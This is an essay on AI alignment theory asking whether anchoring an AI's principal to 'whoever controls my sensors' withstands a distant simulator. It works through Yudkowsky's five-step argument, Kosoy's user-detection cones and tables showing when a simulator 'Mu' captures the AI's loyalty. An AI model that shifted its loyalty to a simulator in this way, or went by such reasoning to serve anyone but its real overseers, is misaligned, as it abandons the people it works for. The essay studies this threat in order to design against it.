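# Does defining an AI's principal as whoever controls its own sensors protect against simulators?

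## Pointing an AI at whoever controls its inputs, and how a simulator could exploit it

An AI's principal is the person or group whose wishes it should serve. A designer can specify the principal by name, by description ("the director of the Elm Street clinic") or by causal role ("whoever types the instructions that reach me"). A sensor anchor uses a causal role, defining the principal as whoever stands in a stated causal relation to the AI's own inputs and outputs.

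A sensor anchor may be vulnerable to a simulator, an agent with enough computing power to run copies of the AI on its own machines and generate everything those copies observe. Inside the copies, the simulator seems to fill the role that the designer reserved for a person. An AI that cannot tell whether it is one of the copies might then decide that it works for the simulator. This would be substitution, in which the AI serves someone other than the person its designers meant because its definition of "principal" picks out that other party, without anyone having to steal a password or touch the hardware.

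### Why a causal role and not a name

To act on "serve Alice", an AI needs a test for being Alice, and that test will be a description, such as a face, a date of birth or a job. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that a description must at some point connect its object to something the speaker currently perceives. Without that link, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains, the description would fail to pick out one thing because of the possibility of reduplication, which means that another object elsewhere fits the description equally well.

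*Transcendental response* (2022), a course handout on Strawson, illustrates this with Gustav Mahler. Suppose a speaker identifies him as the composer of the Sixth Symphony, Alma Mahler's husband, and an Austrian who died in 1911. Another man in some remote part of the universe may fit that whole description. But if music is playing and the speaker identifies Mahler as the author of *that music*, this rules out the other man. He may have written an identical symphony, but he did not write the one playing in the room.

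The phrase "the one typing to me" works the same way for an AI. "Me" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it and where, like "here" or "my". An identical clinic director on a distant planet is not typing to this AI, so the phrase does not refer to that director. This helps a designer who worries about look-alikes, and it takes only one short phrase.

But the handout describes two limits of pointing, and both apply to the AI. Pointing works because it fixes the scene in which the hearer has to search, and an AI that might be a copy does not know which scene it is in. A gesture alone also leaves open what is being pointed at. In the handout's example, the music playing is a badly garbled version of the Sixth Symphony that somebody else wrote, and it is unclear whether "the author of that music" means Mahler or the other composer. Pointing at the source of a keystroke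 is ambiguous in the same way, because behind each keystroke are a finger, a keyboard controller, some driver software and perhaps a manager who told Alice what to write.

A designer could try to avoid all this by defining the AI's goal in terms of the input data alone, without reference to its causes, but that fails for a different reason. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), describes an AI that learns about strawberries through a webcam. If it learns that a strawberry is a certain pattern of pixels, it can meet its goal by holding a photograph up to the lens, although its teacher meant the thing in front of the camera that causes the pixels. *Environmental goals*, also on Arbital, describes a human who presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on a plate. A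 capable enough system could fool the human with a fake apricot, take over the button, change what the button does to its input, or seize the input channel directly. Similarly, an AI built to satisfy a pattern of keystrokes could type the pattern itself, which would gain it nothing if its goal were to satisfy the person behind the keystrokes.

So there are sound reasons to have the AI care about causes, and the more it does for its principal unasked, the more depends on getting the cause right. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks designs by how much they rely on a model of the user. A system at the bottom, told to cure a cancer, may propose a plan that kills the patient, and the user has to catch and veto it. A system higher up has a psychological model of the user and infers that the user wants the patient healthy. A system at the top does what the user would have asked for with far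 better knowledge. If a system at the bottom just executes typed commands, a mistake about who typed them doesn't change what it does. Substitution is mostly a danger for systems near the top, because they act on the typist's wishes, including those that never appeared in the text.

### Alice, Mu and ten identical runs

Suppose Alice is typing at a keyboard to an AI that runs in base reality, the world that is not computed inside another world. We will call it the unsimulated AI. Its human designers told it to serve whoever controls its sensors, and they meant Alice.

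A civilisation called Mu is too far from Alice for any signal to pass between them. Mu has worked out what AIs built by people like Alice's colleagues would be like, and it runs nine simulated copies of this one. In each copy, a program that Mu wrote produces the keystrokes. Everything the AI observes, including the text, is identical to what it observes when Alice is typing. Alice is at the keyboard in only one of the ten runs.

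Because the ten runs share their code and observations, they also act alike, except for differences caused by any random numbers they draw. Nine of them act inside Mu's computers, where Mu could have had whatever it liked anyway. Mu wants the action taken by the tenth, which is in Alice's world.

The AI might know every fact in the last three paragraphs and still not know which of the ten runs is its own. This is self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable agents one is, even when one knows all the facts about the world. For this AI, the simulation hypothesis is that a simulator produces its observations. If it gives each of the ten runs equal weight, that hypothesis gets a probability of 9/10. Equal weight is only one way to assign the probabilities, and a contested one, but it makes the attack easiest to see.

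### How the reference moves

The fullest short statement of the attack comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an Arbital article last updated in March 2016. A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds humans at practically every mental task, and Mu counts as one. With Alice and Mu filled in, the argument goes like this:

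1. The designers give the AI a goal that mentions the causes of its sense data: find out who is behind these keystrokes, and do what that party really wants.
2. Mu runs many copies that the AI cannot tell apart from itself by looking inward. (They need not be perfect duplicates, so long as the AI has no test that separates them.)
3. The AI asks what most probably causes its keystrokes. In nine runs out of ten the cause is Mu's program, so it answers "Mu".
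4. It puts that answer into its goal. "Who is behind these keystrokes" now refers to Mu.
5. It works out what Mu would want done and does it. If it happens to be the AI in front of Alice, Alice's machine is now working for Mu.

The AI's belief about its environment changes without anyone editing its values. The goal's wording is the same at step 5 as at step 1, but the new belief changes whom the goal refers to. Yudkowsky compares this to a remote root attack, in which an intruder gains complete control of a computer from a distance.

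Mu seems to need little compute for what it may gain. It runs an early AI nine times, and in return it may gain influence over everything that AI and its successors could ever affect, which is an enormous region if the system goes on to spread through space. If the AI simply serves the likeliest candidate and counts runs equally, Mu needs only two copies rather than nine, since two already put the probability of Mu at 2/3.

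The attack does not work on every AI. Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which he would expect it to go through by default.

The AI must use naturalized induction or something close to it, which means reasoning about its observations as a physical part of the world and asking which world it is in and where in that world it sits. Some designs would fail at this. Rolf Nelson cites AIXItl, a bounded version of a theoretical learning agent called AIXI. AIXItl cannot reason constructively about a world containing computers as powerful as itself, such as a simulator's.

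The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to have a reason to simulate it. This means expecting them to care what happens in its part of the universe and to use a logical decision theory. An agent using such a theory chooses as though it were deciding the output of its own reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including inside someone else's accurate prediction of it.

Finally, a simulator must be able to manipulate the AI's preferences by changing its beliefs about its surroundings. A sensor anchor appears to satisfy this condition by construction, because the AI has to identify its principal from among the causes of its inputs. Of the three conditions, only this one is directly controlled by the person writing the definition.

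The second condition is the easiest to doubt. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence considering outside simulators has no particular reason to think they care what it does to humans. This argument concerns a hostile AI and human survival, so it does not fully apply to Mu, which wants resources and may be indifferent to Alice. But it does show how much the AI has to guess, since it must assign aims to agents it has never observed. If it imagines many simulators with conflicting aims, it may not single out any one of them as the most likely cause of its keystrokes.

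Mu sends nothing to Alice's office, so the harm, as Yudkowsky stresses, comes from the AI's own model of Mu. The AI predicts that Mu would run copies of it, concludes that it is probably one of them, and acts accordingly. Mu would most like the AI to make this prediction without Mu having to run the copies, but an AI that predicts well would foresee that Mu would skip them. Under logical decision theory, Mu treats the AI's prediction as tied to its own choice, which gives it a reason to actually run the copies. The AI's belief that they exist is then correct. That makes it hard to dismiss the problem as an error in the AI's reasoning, although Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, says in the comments on Arbital that he would class extreme confidence in being simulated as a failure of learning.

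### From deterring a hostile AI to capturing a helpful one

The idea began as a defence. In 2007 Nelson proposed, on the SL4 mailing list and then on a blog, that humanity could restrain a rogue AI by promising to simulate such AIs later if things went well. A rogue AI that suspected it was in one of those simulations would have a motive to behave. Nelson soon noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004 with a human villain, Dr. Evil. Elga concluded, not entirely comfortably, that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) turned the idea into a security problem. It considered attempts to define a human mathematically, using the shortest program that reproduces the human's behaviour. A simulator with far greater resources, able to alter the human's surroundings, could control what such a definition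 yields without the human noticing. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the defensive version its usual name, anthropic capture, which the EA Forum defines as a control method in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to act in ways its simulators will reward. Yudkowsky's article credits Christiano with the security observation and Nelson with a less general forerunner. Christiano declined the credit in the comments, saying the issue had been clear to many people earlier.

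The defensive and hostile versions share their first steps but influence the AI in different ways. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) gives a numerical example of the defensive version. A future civilisation simulates young AIs that have just taken over their worlds, and gives ten real planets to each one that leaves the humans alone. An AI that spares humanity loses one planet if it is in base reality and gains ten if it is in the simulation. If it values planets in proportion to their number, the deal is worth taking once the probability of simulation passes 1/11, or about 9%. The AI keeps its original goal, such as making paperclips, throughout. Mu instead relies on the sensor-anchored AI's loyalty and changes whom it is loyal to, without offering it anything. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* accordingly lists blackmail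 by an imagined superintelligence as a separate problem from this one.

Nelson's doubts are the most useful part of the record for someone designing a helpful AI, because anything that would make the deterrent fail might also make Mu fail. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) points out that people do not change their behaviour when they hear simulation arguments, and that whatever explains this might also apply to many other powerful minds. A 2007 list on the same blog adds that the builders might program in an axiom that the AI's world is not a simulation, or that the AI's goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. Nelson counted these as threats to the plan, but a designer in Alice's position would want to know whether any of them can be built in on purpose, and whether defining the principal in terms of "my sensors" already does this.

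### What "my sensors" would have to exclude

Defining the principal as whoever controls the AI's own sensors arguably does protect against simulators. The unsimulated AI's sensors are a keyboard and a camera in Alice's office, which Mu has never touched. When that AI says "my sensors", it refers to those devices, however many copies Mu runs elsewhere. On this reading, Mu controls the inputs of the nine copies but not those of the unsimulated AI. But when a copy says "my sensors", it seems to refer to a stream of data inside Mu's computer, so it is unclear whether the definition excludes Mu. If it doesn't, the problem may be that the AI doesn't know which copy it is, rather than how the definition is worded.

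## Turning "whoever controls my sensors" into a testable definition

Even without a simulator, "whoever controls my sensors" doesn't single out Alice. Her keyboard, her operating system, her employer and the hosting company whose machines run the AI could each have changed the character that arrived, so each has some control over the input. The keyboard is too close to the input to be the principal, and the employer and the customers whose orders it was passing on are probably too far from it. A usable definition must specify how close a cause has to be and what kind of thing it has to be.

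Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed such a rule, called "user detection". It is part of a wider alignment protocol, PreDCA, but can be understood on its own. The rule measures influence in bits, and nearness by how long a signal takes to travel from the AI and back.

### Measuring influence

The unit of influence is mutual information. For two variables X and Y, as *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) defines it, this is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when one observes X:

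I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.

Suppose the AI receives a single character, 0 or 1, and consider a counterfactual in which Alice chooses it by tossing a fair coin. The input has 1 bit of uncertainty before the toss. The keyboard makes no errors, so anyone who sees Alice's coin knows the input exactly, which leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the coin and the input is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

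Bob is a colleague who advises Alice. She types what he recommends three times in four and the opposite one time in four. If Bob's advice is random, the input is again uncertain by 1 bit beforehand. Someone who hears the advice still faces a gamble at 3 to 1, with an entropy of

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits

so Bob's mutual information with the input is about 0.19 bits. A threshold of 0.5 bits selects Alice alone. Bob's figure may look low for someone who gets his way three times in four, but he would get his way half the time even if Alice ignored him.

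The threshold is somewhat fragile. Bob passes it once Alice follows his advice about 89% of the time, and if she always follows it, he scores 1 bit, the same as she does. The threshold also has to be a rate per character, because over 100 characters, with fresh advice on each, Bob's total is about 19 bits.

The test needs random actions because a record of what people actually did can mislead. Suppose Carol, in another building, is typing from the same script as Alice. If the AI hasn't seen the script, an observer could predict the AI's input from Carol's keystrokes, although nothing she types affects that input. This is confounding, where a common cause makes two things vary together. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) describes how it blurs the difference between association and causal effect in a network. If Carol types at random instead, her keystrokes no longer match the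 AI's input and her score falls to zero. Ay and Polani's "information flow", published in 2008 and set out in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), is a general measure of this kind. It is the mutual information between two sets of variables when an intervention randomises the first. Kosoy's test is much the same, with one agent's action as the first variable and another agent's observations as the second.

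Randomising also avoids underrating the influence of a user whom the AI knows well. If the AI can already predict that Alice will type 1, her actual keystroke removes no uncertainty, so ordinary mutual information gives her zero influence over an input she completely controls. Some interventional measures have the same defect. *The Causal Information Bottleneck* also defines a "causal information gain", which is the ordinary entropy of the effect minus the average entropy left after an intervention sets the cause. Both terms are zero for a predictable Alice, so she again scores zero. She gets her full bit of influence if the counterfactual makes her keystroke random.

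Someone still has to choose which random actions to consider and how likely each one is. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) makes this point about its own measure, and here the choice can change who qualifies as the principal. Suppose an engineer at the hosting company can overwrite the AI's input. If the counterfactual has her write 0 or 1 with equal chance, she scores 1 bit, as much as Alice. If it has her leave the input alone 98% of the time and write each digit 1% of the time, she scores 0.02 bits. The first version measures who could control the input, while the second is closer to measuring who normally does. A designer should choose between them explicitly, since a simulator may be able to rewrite everything a copy observes but rarely do so.

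### From the AI to the user and back

Information alone can't separate Alice from an adviser she always obeys, so Kosoy's definition also uses time. It works like this:

1. Take two agents. In a counterfactual, let one of them act at random at some point on its timeline, and measure the mutual information with what the other observes over some interval. If there is enough of it, the action lies in the causal past of those observations.
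2. Apply this test with the AI as the one acting, at its origin. Everything its action can influence makes up a future cone. (The name recalls the light cone in physics, the region that a signal from an event can reach.)
3. Apply the test again with the AI as the observer, at a later time t on its own timeline. Everything that can influence what it observes by then makes up a past cone.
4. Find where the cones intersect. An agent there can have felt the AI's influence and can still influence the AI by time t.
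5. Increase t from zero. To a first approximation, the user is the first agent to meet the intersection, provided it is also a precursor, a requirement explained below.

One way to write the condition uses a threshold θ. An agent meets the intersection at time t if there is some moment s on its timeline for which both of these hold:

I(AI's random action at its origin; what the agent has observed by s) ≥ θ

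I(agent's random action at s; what the AI has observed by t) ≥ θ

The user is then the precursor with the smallest t.

So t is roughly the length of a round trip. Say Alice reads the AI's first character and answers within 2 seconds. Bob reads over her shoulder, and his advice affects the input after 10 seconds. Alice's employer sees a weekly summary, so that round trip takes days. Mu is on a distant planet and can't exchange signals with Alice's office, so it never completes a round trip with the unsimulated AI.

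Requiring a loop excludes some causes that a one-way test would include. If a television is on behind Alice, the newsreader affects the AI's camera image within a second or so. But the newsreader can't see what the AI does, so the first inequality fails.

Kosoy's later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes the setting where this should work best. The AI starts running in a room with one person. The person can read every character the AI prints, and the AI can watch the person through a camera. During the AI's early history, this creates a short, tight causal loop that it shares with no other agent. Emphasizing early history should also help against a thief who sits down at Alice's keyboard a year later. But the rule doesn't test who is entitled to give instructions, so a thief who is there when the AI first starts, and could have prevented it from starting, qualifies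 as its principal.

### Fixing the time and comparing the bits

The definition so far uses the same threshold in both directions, but Kosoy points out that the directions differ. The user can see every symbol on the display, so the AI's actions should have nearly the maximum possible mutual information with the user's observations. It is much less clear that the AI's sensors can register every nerve signal leaving the user's brain.

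Suppose Alice's random action consists of 10 bits of movement in her fingers, face and posture, and the keyboard and camera capture 4 of them. A threshold of 5 bits would exclude her, even though nobody has more influence on the AI. To set the threshold, the designer would have to guess how much of a person's action the sensors will capture.

Kosoy's variant avoids that guess. The designer fixes t at a value where only the user should meet the intersection, and the AI selects the agent that meets it at the highest threshold. In effect, each agent's score is the smaller of its two mutual informations, at whichever moment s makes that score highest. With t fixed at one minute, both Alice and Bob have time to respond. Alice scores 1 bit and Bob 0.19, so the AI selects Alice without the designer choosing a cutoff of 0.5. If Alice's sensors lost half of every signal, her lead over Bob would shrink,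 but the designer wouldn't need to retune anything.

This moves some of the guesswork to the choice of t, which must be long enough for Alice to read and answer. If she starts the AI and leaves right away, the highest scorer in the first minute may be someone else. Taking the highest scorer also picks a user even when every candidate is poor. With a threshold, the AI can find that there is no clear user, or several, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* Kosoy has the AI discard any hypothesis in which that happens.

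### Why the user must come first

An AI that only had to serve the agent in its tightest loop could build that agent itself. It could write a small program, connect the program directly to its own inputs and outputs, and treat it as the user. The program's round trip would take milliseconds and lose no information, so the program would beat Alice on time and bits. The AI could also give the program wishes that were very easy to satisfy.

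Kosoy blocks this by requiring the user to be a precursor. An agent is a precursor of the AI if, by following some policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), it could have prevented the AI's program from ever running. Alice qualifies if she could have declined to switch the AI on, but the helper program doesn't, because it exists only as a result of what the AI did.

By itself, this is a weak filter. The electrician who wired the office is also a precursor, and so is almost anyone who could have got into the building beforehand with a hammer. It mainly rules out the AI's own creations and people born too late, so the cones have to exclude the other wrong candidates. An AI that runs for several decades therefore can't acquire a principal who was born after it started.

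The AI might also change Alice instead of replacing her. It could persuade her to want less, and then give her that. Kosoy would have the AI serve the user as she was before it began to influence her, so that it gains nothing by changing her later. Kosoy treats an agent as a program, which has a response to every situation, including ones Alice has never met, so the AI needn't be limited to what she had done by then.

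The table applies the tests to the candidates in and around Alice's office. The times are illustrative.

| Candidate | Agent? | Precursor? | Shortest round trip | Bits reaching the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | No | Not applicable | Milliseconds | 1 |
| Helper program written by the AI | Yes | No | Milliseconds | 1 |
| Alice | Yes | Yes | 2 seconds | 1 |
| Bob | Yes | Yes | 10 seconds | 0.19 |
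| Hosting engineer | Yes | Yes | A day, when she reads the logs | 0.02 or 1, depending on the random actions |
| Mu, from its own planet | Yes | No | Never | 0 |

### What the AI's world model must already contain

The first test in the table is whether each candidate is an agent, and it is the only test that excludes the operating system. So the AI needs a world model that contains agents, or a way to find them in one that doesn't.

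*Discovering Agents* (2022) gives a procedure for finding agents in a causal model from experimental data. Its models include "mechanism" variables, which describe how the ordinary variables behave, and an agent is a system that adapts when the mechanisms of its environment change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent in only one of the two versions. That would be a serious flaw in a definition of the principal, because whether Alice counted would depend on how the AI wrote down its model.

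Kosoy prefers to score how agentic a policy is. A policy scores high if it does well at maximising some goal, with a deduction for complexity to rule out contrived goals. Without the deduction, a rock would count as an agent whose goal is to do what rocks do. The score still needs a cutoff. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that a badly chosen cutoff, or another agent in the room, could lead to an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a teleporter merges a scientist with an insect that got into the chamber.

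Software may be a bigger problem than insects. If an AI writing assistant on Alice's computer drafts her messages and reads the replies, it is an agent in a faster loop than hers. It is also a precursor if it was installed early enough to have interfered with the new AI's installation. The cone definition would then select the assistant, unless a further test restricts the candidates to humans.

Even after the AI has found Alice, it has to decide where the boundary between her and her environment lies. Her output might be the movement of her muscles or the electrical activity at the surface of her brain. Kosoy also asks whether an AI that receives signals from sensors attached to a person's muscles would learn a pointer to the muscles or to the sensors. The hope is that a good enough theory of agents will settle such questions, but Kosoy doesn't know what the answer would be for humans.

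The definition also relies on counterfactual actions, which are hard to define. To test whether Alice is a precursor, the AI must consider a world in which she doesn't switch it on. But its hypothesis about the world may already imply that she does. In Kosoy's formalism, imposing the contrary action on such a hypothesis produces a contradiction, so the AI has nothing to evaluate. Kosoy suggests that the AI also examine coarser versions of the hypothesis, which leave Alice's choice open and take little more to describe. This may work, though Kosoy lists major conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor among the main worries about the whole approach.

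Finally, the model must specify the AI's own location, because one cone starts at the AI's origin and the other at time t on its timeline. For a system like today's language models, the origin isn't obvious. If it is the start of training, the engineers who ran the training were in the loop long before Alice. If it is the start of the current conversation, Alice comes first, but so would anyone else who started a conversation.

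Kosoy's proposal builds on a theory that tries to supply this marker. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes a mathematical operation that takes a hypothesis about the world and determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. An AI can use it to look for its own program in the world as it would look for anything else. That may be enough when the program runs on one machine, but in the example with Mu it runs in ten places, and in nine of them the keystrokes come from a different source than in the tenth.

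Kosoy first proposed user detection with a warning that the AI would probably still need a separate check for malign agents, because a cleverly arranged simulation hypothesis might lead the AI to identify a malign agent as the user. Kosoy later wrote more hopefully that the protocol might be immune to such hypotheses without an explicit filter. That hope depends on a conjecture that the AI and its user will reach similar beliefs about the world if they start from similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. Alice's winning row in the table assumes a model of the world in which she is at the keyboard. The AI would have to work out every row again for a model in which Mu's program produces the keystrokes.

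## Whom the definition picks out inside a simulated copy

The definition "whoever controls my sensors" is worded the same in all ten runs, but whom it refers to can differ between runs because it contains "my".

### One rule and ten references

The philosopher David Kaplan, in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, separates two kinds of meaning that words such as "I" and "yesterday" have, content and character. Suppose Kaplan says "I was insulted yesterday". The content is what he says on that occasion, roughly that David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973. Another speaker would say something different with the same words, and so would Kaplan on another day. The character is the fixed rule that all these uses share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* describes it as a function from contexts to contents, where a context includes at least an agent, a time, a place and a possible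 world. For "I", the function returns the agent of the context.

"My sensors" works the same way, with each run as a separate context. The definition therefore has one character but ten contents, one for each run, and we can't say whom it picks out until someone specifies a run.

A designer might try to fix the reference with Kaplan's device "dthat", which takes a description and keeps only the object it describes. If Fido is the one dog the speaker sees, "dthat[the dog I see now]" refers to Fido, even when the speaker considers situations in which some other dog is standing there. An AI whose principal is just whoever controls the keyboard could become its own principal by seizing the keyboard, but if it has fixed the reference to Alice, she remains the principal even when it considers such a plan. But each copy would fix the reference in its own context, so if Mu controls a copy's inputs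 when it starts up, Mu becomes that copy's principal permanently.

It is also somewhat unclear whose context counts, because the designers write the definition at one time and the AI reads it at another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, "now" on a postcard about the rain in Venice means the time of writing, but "now" in a will ("if my lawyer is reading this, I am now dead") means the time of reading. In a third example, Homer writes "I am leaving you in charge of my affairs" in a note to his butler. If Homer's wife finds the note, "you" still seems to mean the butler.

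Alice's colleagues could say that they addressed their definition to the machine in her office, so a copy that reads it is like the wife reading Homer's note. They may well be right about what the words mean, but this doesn't help a copy much, because unlike the wife, who knows that she isn't the butler, the copy doesn't know that it isn't the machine in Alice's office. And if Mu's simulation includes the designers, then the simulated designers addressed their definition to the copy.

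### What "human" and "keyboard" mean in a copy

A more concrete phrase, such as "the human at my keyboard", might work better because it seems to exclude Mu, which isn't human and doesn't sit at a keyboard. But a copy has only ever dealt with simulated humans and simulated keyboards, and this may affect what its words mean.

Hilary Putnam's brain in a vat is the standard example. A computer has always supplied all of the brain's experiences. Putnam's argument relies on a causal constraint. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states it, a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. The brain in the vat has never encountered an ordinary brain, so its word "brain" refers to something in the simulation. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking about the organ in the vat, and the thought is false.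 By the same reasoning, the word "human", used inside a simulated copy, refers to simulated humans.

The causal theory requires an "appropriate" connection, but David Chalmers (2003) objects in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that it doesn't specify what kind is enough. A copy's inputs are causally connected to a simulated Alice, if there is one, and also to Mu's hardware and to Mu, so the constraint alone doesn't determine which of them the definition picks out.

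Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Chalmers argues that people who have always lived in a simulation aren't massively deceived, because their tables and hands exist and are made of bits. Gaultier (2023) quotes a later version of the argument that uses trees as the example. Someone who grew up inside a simulated universe can truly say that it contains trees, because "tree" for that person means a digital tree, while someone who grew up outside all simulations would say that it contains none. On this view, a copy that thinks "there is a human at my keyboard" is right, provided Mu has simulated one, and the human it means is the simulated Alice.

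Terry Horgan disagrees. He holds that a mind in a simulation has systematically false beliefs about its surroundings and that its spatial words can't refer to digital patterns. Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that the grounds for ruling these patterns out are unclear. If Horgan is right, "the human at my keyboard" refers to nobody when a simulated copy of the AI uses it. That is better for Alice than if it referred to Mu, but the designer then has to decide what an AI without a principal should do.

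The most useful part of Chalmers's discussion for choosing the wording is his account of which words change their reference inside a simulation. Names such as "Tucson" and words for natural kinds, such as "hair", "brain" and "water", refer there to the simulated versions. Chalmers calls words that don't shift, such as "friend", "philosopher" and "action", semantically neutral, so a being in a simulation can have friends in exactly our sense of the word. Neutral words also get around Putnam's argument, because a brain in a vat can drop the word "brain" and think, truly, that its inputs come from a computer simulation of a world. An AI could do the same, so it can't use Putnam's argument to prove by reflection that it isn't a copy.

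"Alice" and "human" seem to work like "Tucson" and "hair". In a copy, they would refer to a simulated person, which excludes Mu. "Agent", "controls" and "input" look neutral, and Mu really is an agent that controls a copy's input. Kosoy's user detection uses only terms of this second kind, such as "program", "action", "observation" and "bit". These terms make the definition precise enough to calculate with, but they also allow it to pick out Mu.

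An AI's history also affects what its words refer to. In Chalmers's view, if kidnappers connected someone to a simulation yesterday and she now seems to be in Las Vegas, she still means the real Las Vegas and is wrong about being there. Suppose a thief copies the AI from Alice's machine and runs it on a server that imitates her. The copy's word "Alice" still refers to Alice, so its belief that she is typing is false. But "whoever controls my sensors" now refers to the thief, so in this case defining the principal by name protects Alice better than defining it by sensor control. Mu's copies are different, because Mu worked out the AI's design from a distance and the copies never had any contact with Alice.

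### Three simulations of the same conversation

Mu's program could produce Alice's keystrokes in at least three ways. To compare them, we can define a user as any agent that could have prevented the AI from running, completes a round trip with it within 5 seconds, and has at least 0.5 bits of influence per character. Alice qualifies, with a round trip of 2 seconds and 1 bit of influence per character.

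**Mu simulates Alice faithfully and only watches.** Mu might need to simulate only Alice, her office and whatever she can see from the window, since Chalmers describes simulations that cover just a subject's surroundings and add more when the subject moves. The simulated Alice reads the copy's output, thinks and types, and she gets the same score as the real Alice.

She might still fail the precursor test, depending on when Mu starts the simulation. If it starts before the simulated AI is switched on, she could have left the AI off. If it starts mid-conversation, with everyone's memories already in place, she only remembers switching the AI on and never had the chance to refuse.

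When the simulated Alice does qualify, little goes wrong. She wants what Alice wants, so an AI that doesn't know which of the two it is working for can do the same thing in either case. The exception is when Mu alters her, for example by simulating a woman who has typed exactly the same words so far but has different wishes. Martín Soto, an alignment researcher, suggested a version of this to Kosoy, in which an attacker keeps the human as the user but gets her subtly wrong in a way that changes what the AI does. Kosoy hopes to rule this out with the conjecture that the AI and its user will come to agree about the world.

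**Mu edits the inputs.** Now the simulated Alice types, and Mu replaces some of her characters. (The ten runs have identical observations, so the edited text has to match what the real Alice types. The simulated Alice's own typing is what differs.) Suppose Mu replaces a share q of the characters with random ones. Half of the replacements happen to match what she typed, so her character reaches the copy wrong with probability q/2. The scores per character are then

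simulated Alice: 1 − H(q/2)

Mu: q

where H(q/2) is the entropy of an event with probability q/2. Mu scores q because someone who knows what Mu did knows the input exactly for that share of the characters and learns nothing about the rest.

| Share Mu replaces | Simulated Alice | Mu | User at 0.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 bits | 0.10 bits | Simulated Alice |
| 30% | 0.39 bits | 0.30 bits | Nobody |
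| 60% | 0.12 bits | 0.60 bits | Mu |

If the AI instead picks the highest scorer as its user, as in Kosoy's variant with a fixed time, its choice changes from the simulated Alice to Mu when Mu replaces about 34% of the characters.

If Mu changes one character in a thousand, its average score is only 0.001 bits, even though that character may be the "y" that approves a payment. I think the definition still gives the right answer. Malicious software that changes one keystroke on the real Alice's computer doesn't become the AI's principal, and an AI that serves Alice should treat the change as tampering.

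**Mu feeds the inputs and simulates no person in detail.** A program imitates Alice's typing, and rendered video supplies the camera's input. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that simulators may build many worlds in which the other people have no minds, because doing so may take fewer resources or be more ethical. Chalmers doubts that anyone could efficiently build an extreme version of such a person, one that looks up stored responses to behave like a person in every situation, because the number of situations grows explosively. But Mu has to imitate only Alice's messages, and only while it runs the copy.

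In this simulation, "the human at my keyboard" refers to nobody. Whom the cone definition selects depends on what Mu does while the program is running. If Mu wrote the program beforehand and then left it alone, there is no user. Mu acted too early to have seen any output, so Mu completes no round trip. The program does complete one, but it isn't a precursor if it started together with the copy, and it may not count as an agent. If Mu checks in every few seconds and adjusts the typing, Mu can score 1 bit and become the user.

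The AI also needs a way to tell whether a hypothesis contains a person or only a person's keystrokes. Soto challenged Kosoy on this with two example programs. One tries to show that a mathematical theory is consistent. The other simulates a room where a computer gives a human an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the theory, and the program reports whether the human screamed. Each program's answer can be worked out from the other's, but only the second program involves a human. Kosoy replied that the second program also computes everything else the human does along the way, and that the formalism can detect these extra computations. By that standard, a program that computes only Alice's keystrokes would not count as Alice.

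### Does Mu control what it only watches?

In the faithful simulation, Mu never changes a keystroke, but it could. Suppose this is enough to count as control, so that the test has Mu write 0 or 1 at random. Mu then scores 1 bit, the same as the simulated Alice. The definition measures time on the AI's own timeline. Mu can halt the simulation, study the copy's last output for a century, choose the next character and restart the simulation without any time passing for the copy. Mu's round trip therefore takes almost no time, while the simulated Alice's takes 2 seconds, so Mu is the nearest agent.

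But the real hosting company's engineer also scores 1 bit on this version of the test, even if she never intervenes. With full access to the server, she can pause the unsimulated AI and its clock, read the last output and change the next character, so her round trip would take almost no time on that clock. If being able to intervene makes Mu a copy's principal, it also makes the hosting company the principal of the AI in Alice's office. A designer who finds the second result absurd should also reject the first.

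The alternative is to measure how much each party normally intervenes. Mu and the hosting company then both score zero as long as they only watch. But the AI has to estimate these habits, and it can't tell a simulator that will never intervene from one that is waiting to do so.

The table gives the results for three wordings when the simulation began before the simulated AI was switched on. The last two columns use the 5-second and 0.5-bit limits.

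| Run | "The human at my keyboard" | Whoever could control the input | Whoever normally controls the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated AI | Alice | Alice and the hosting company | Alice |
| Mu watches a faithful simulation | Simulated Alice | Simulated Alice and Mu | Simulated Alice |
| Mu replaces 60% of the characters | Simulated Alice | Mu | Mu |
| Mu steers a typing program, with no detailed person | Nobody | Mu | Mu |

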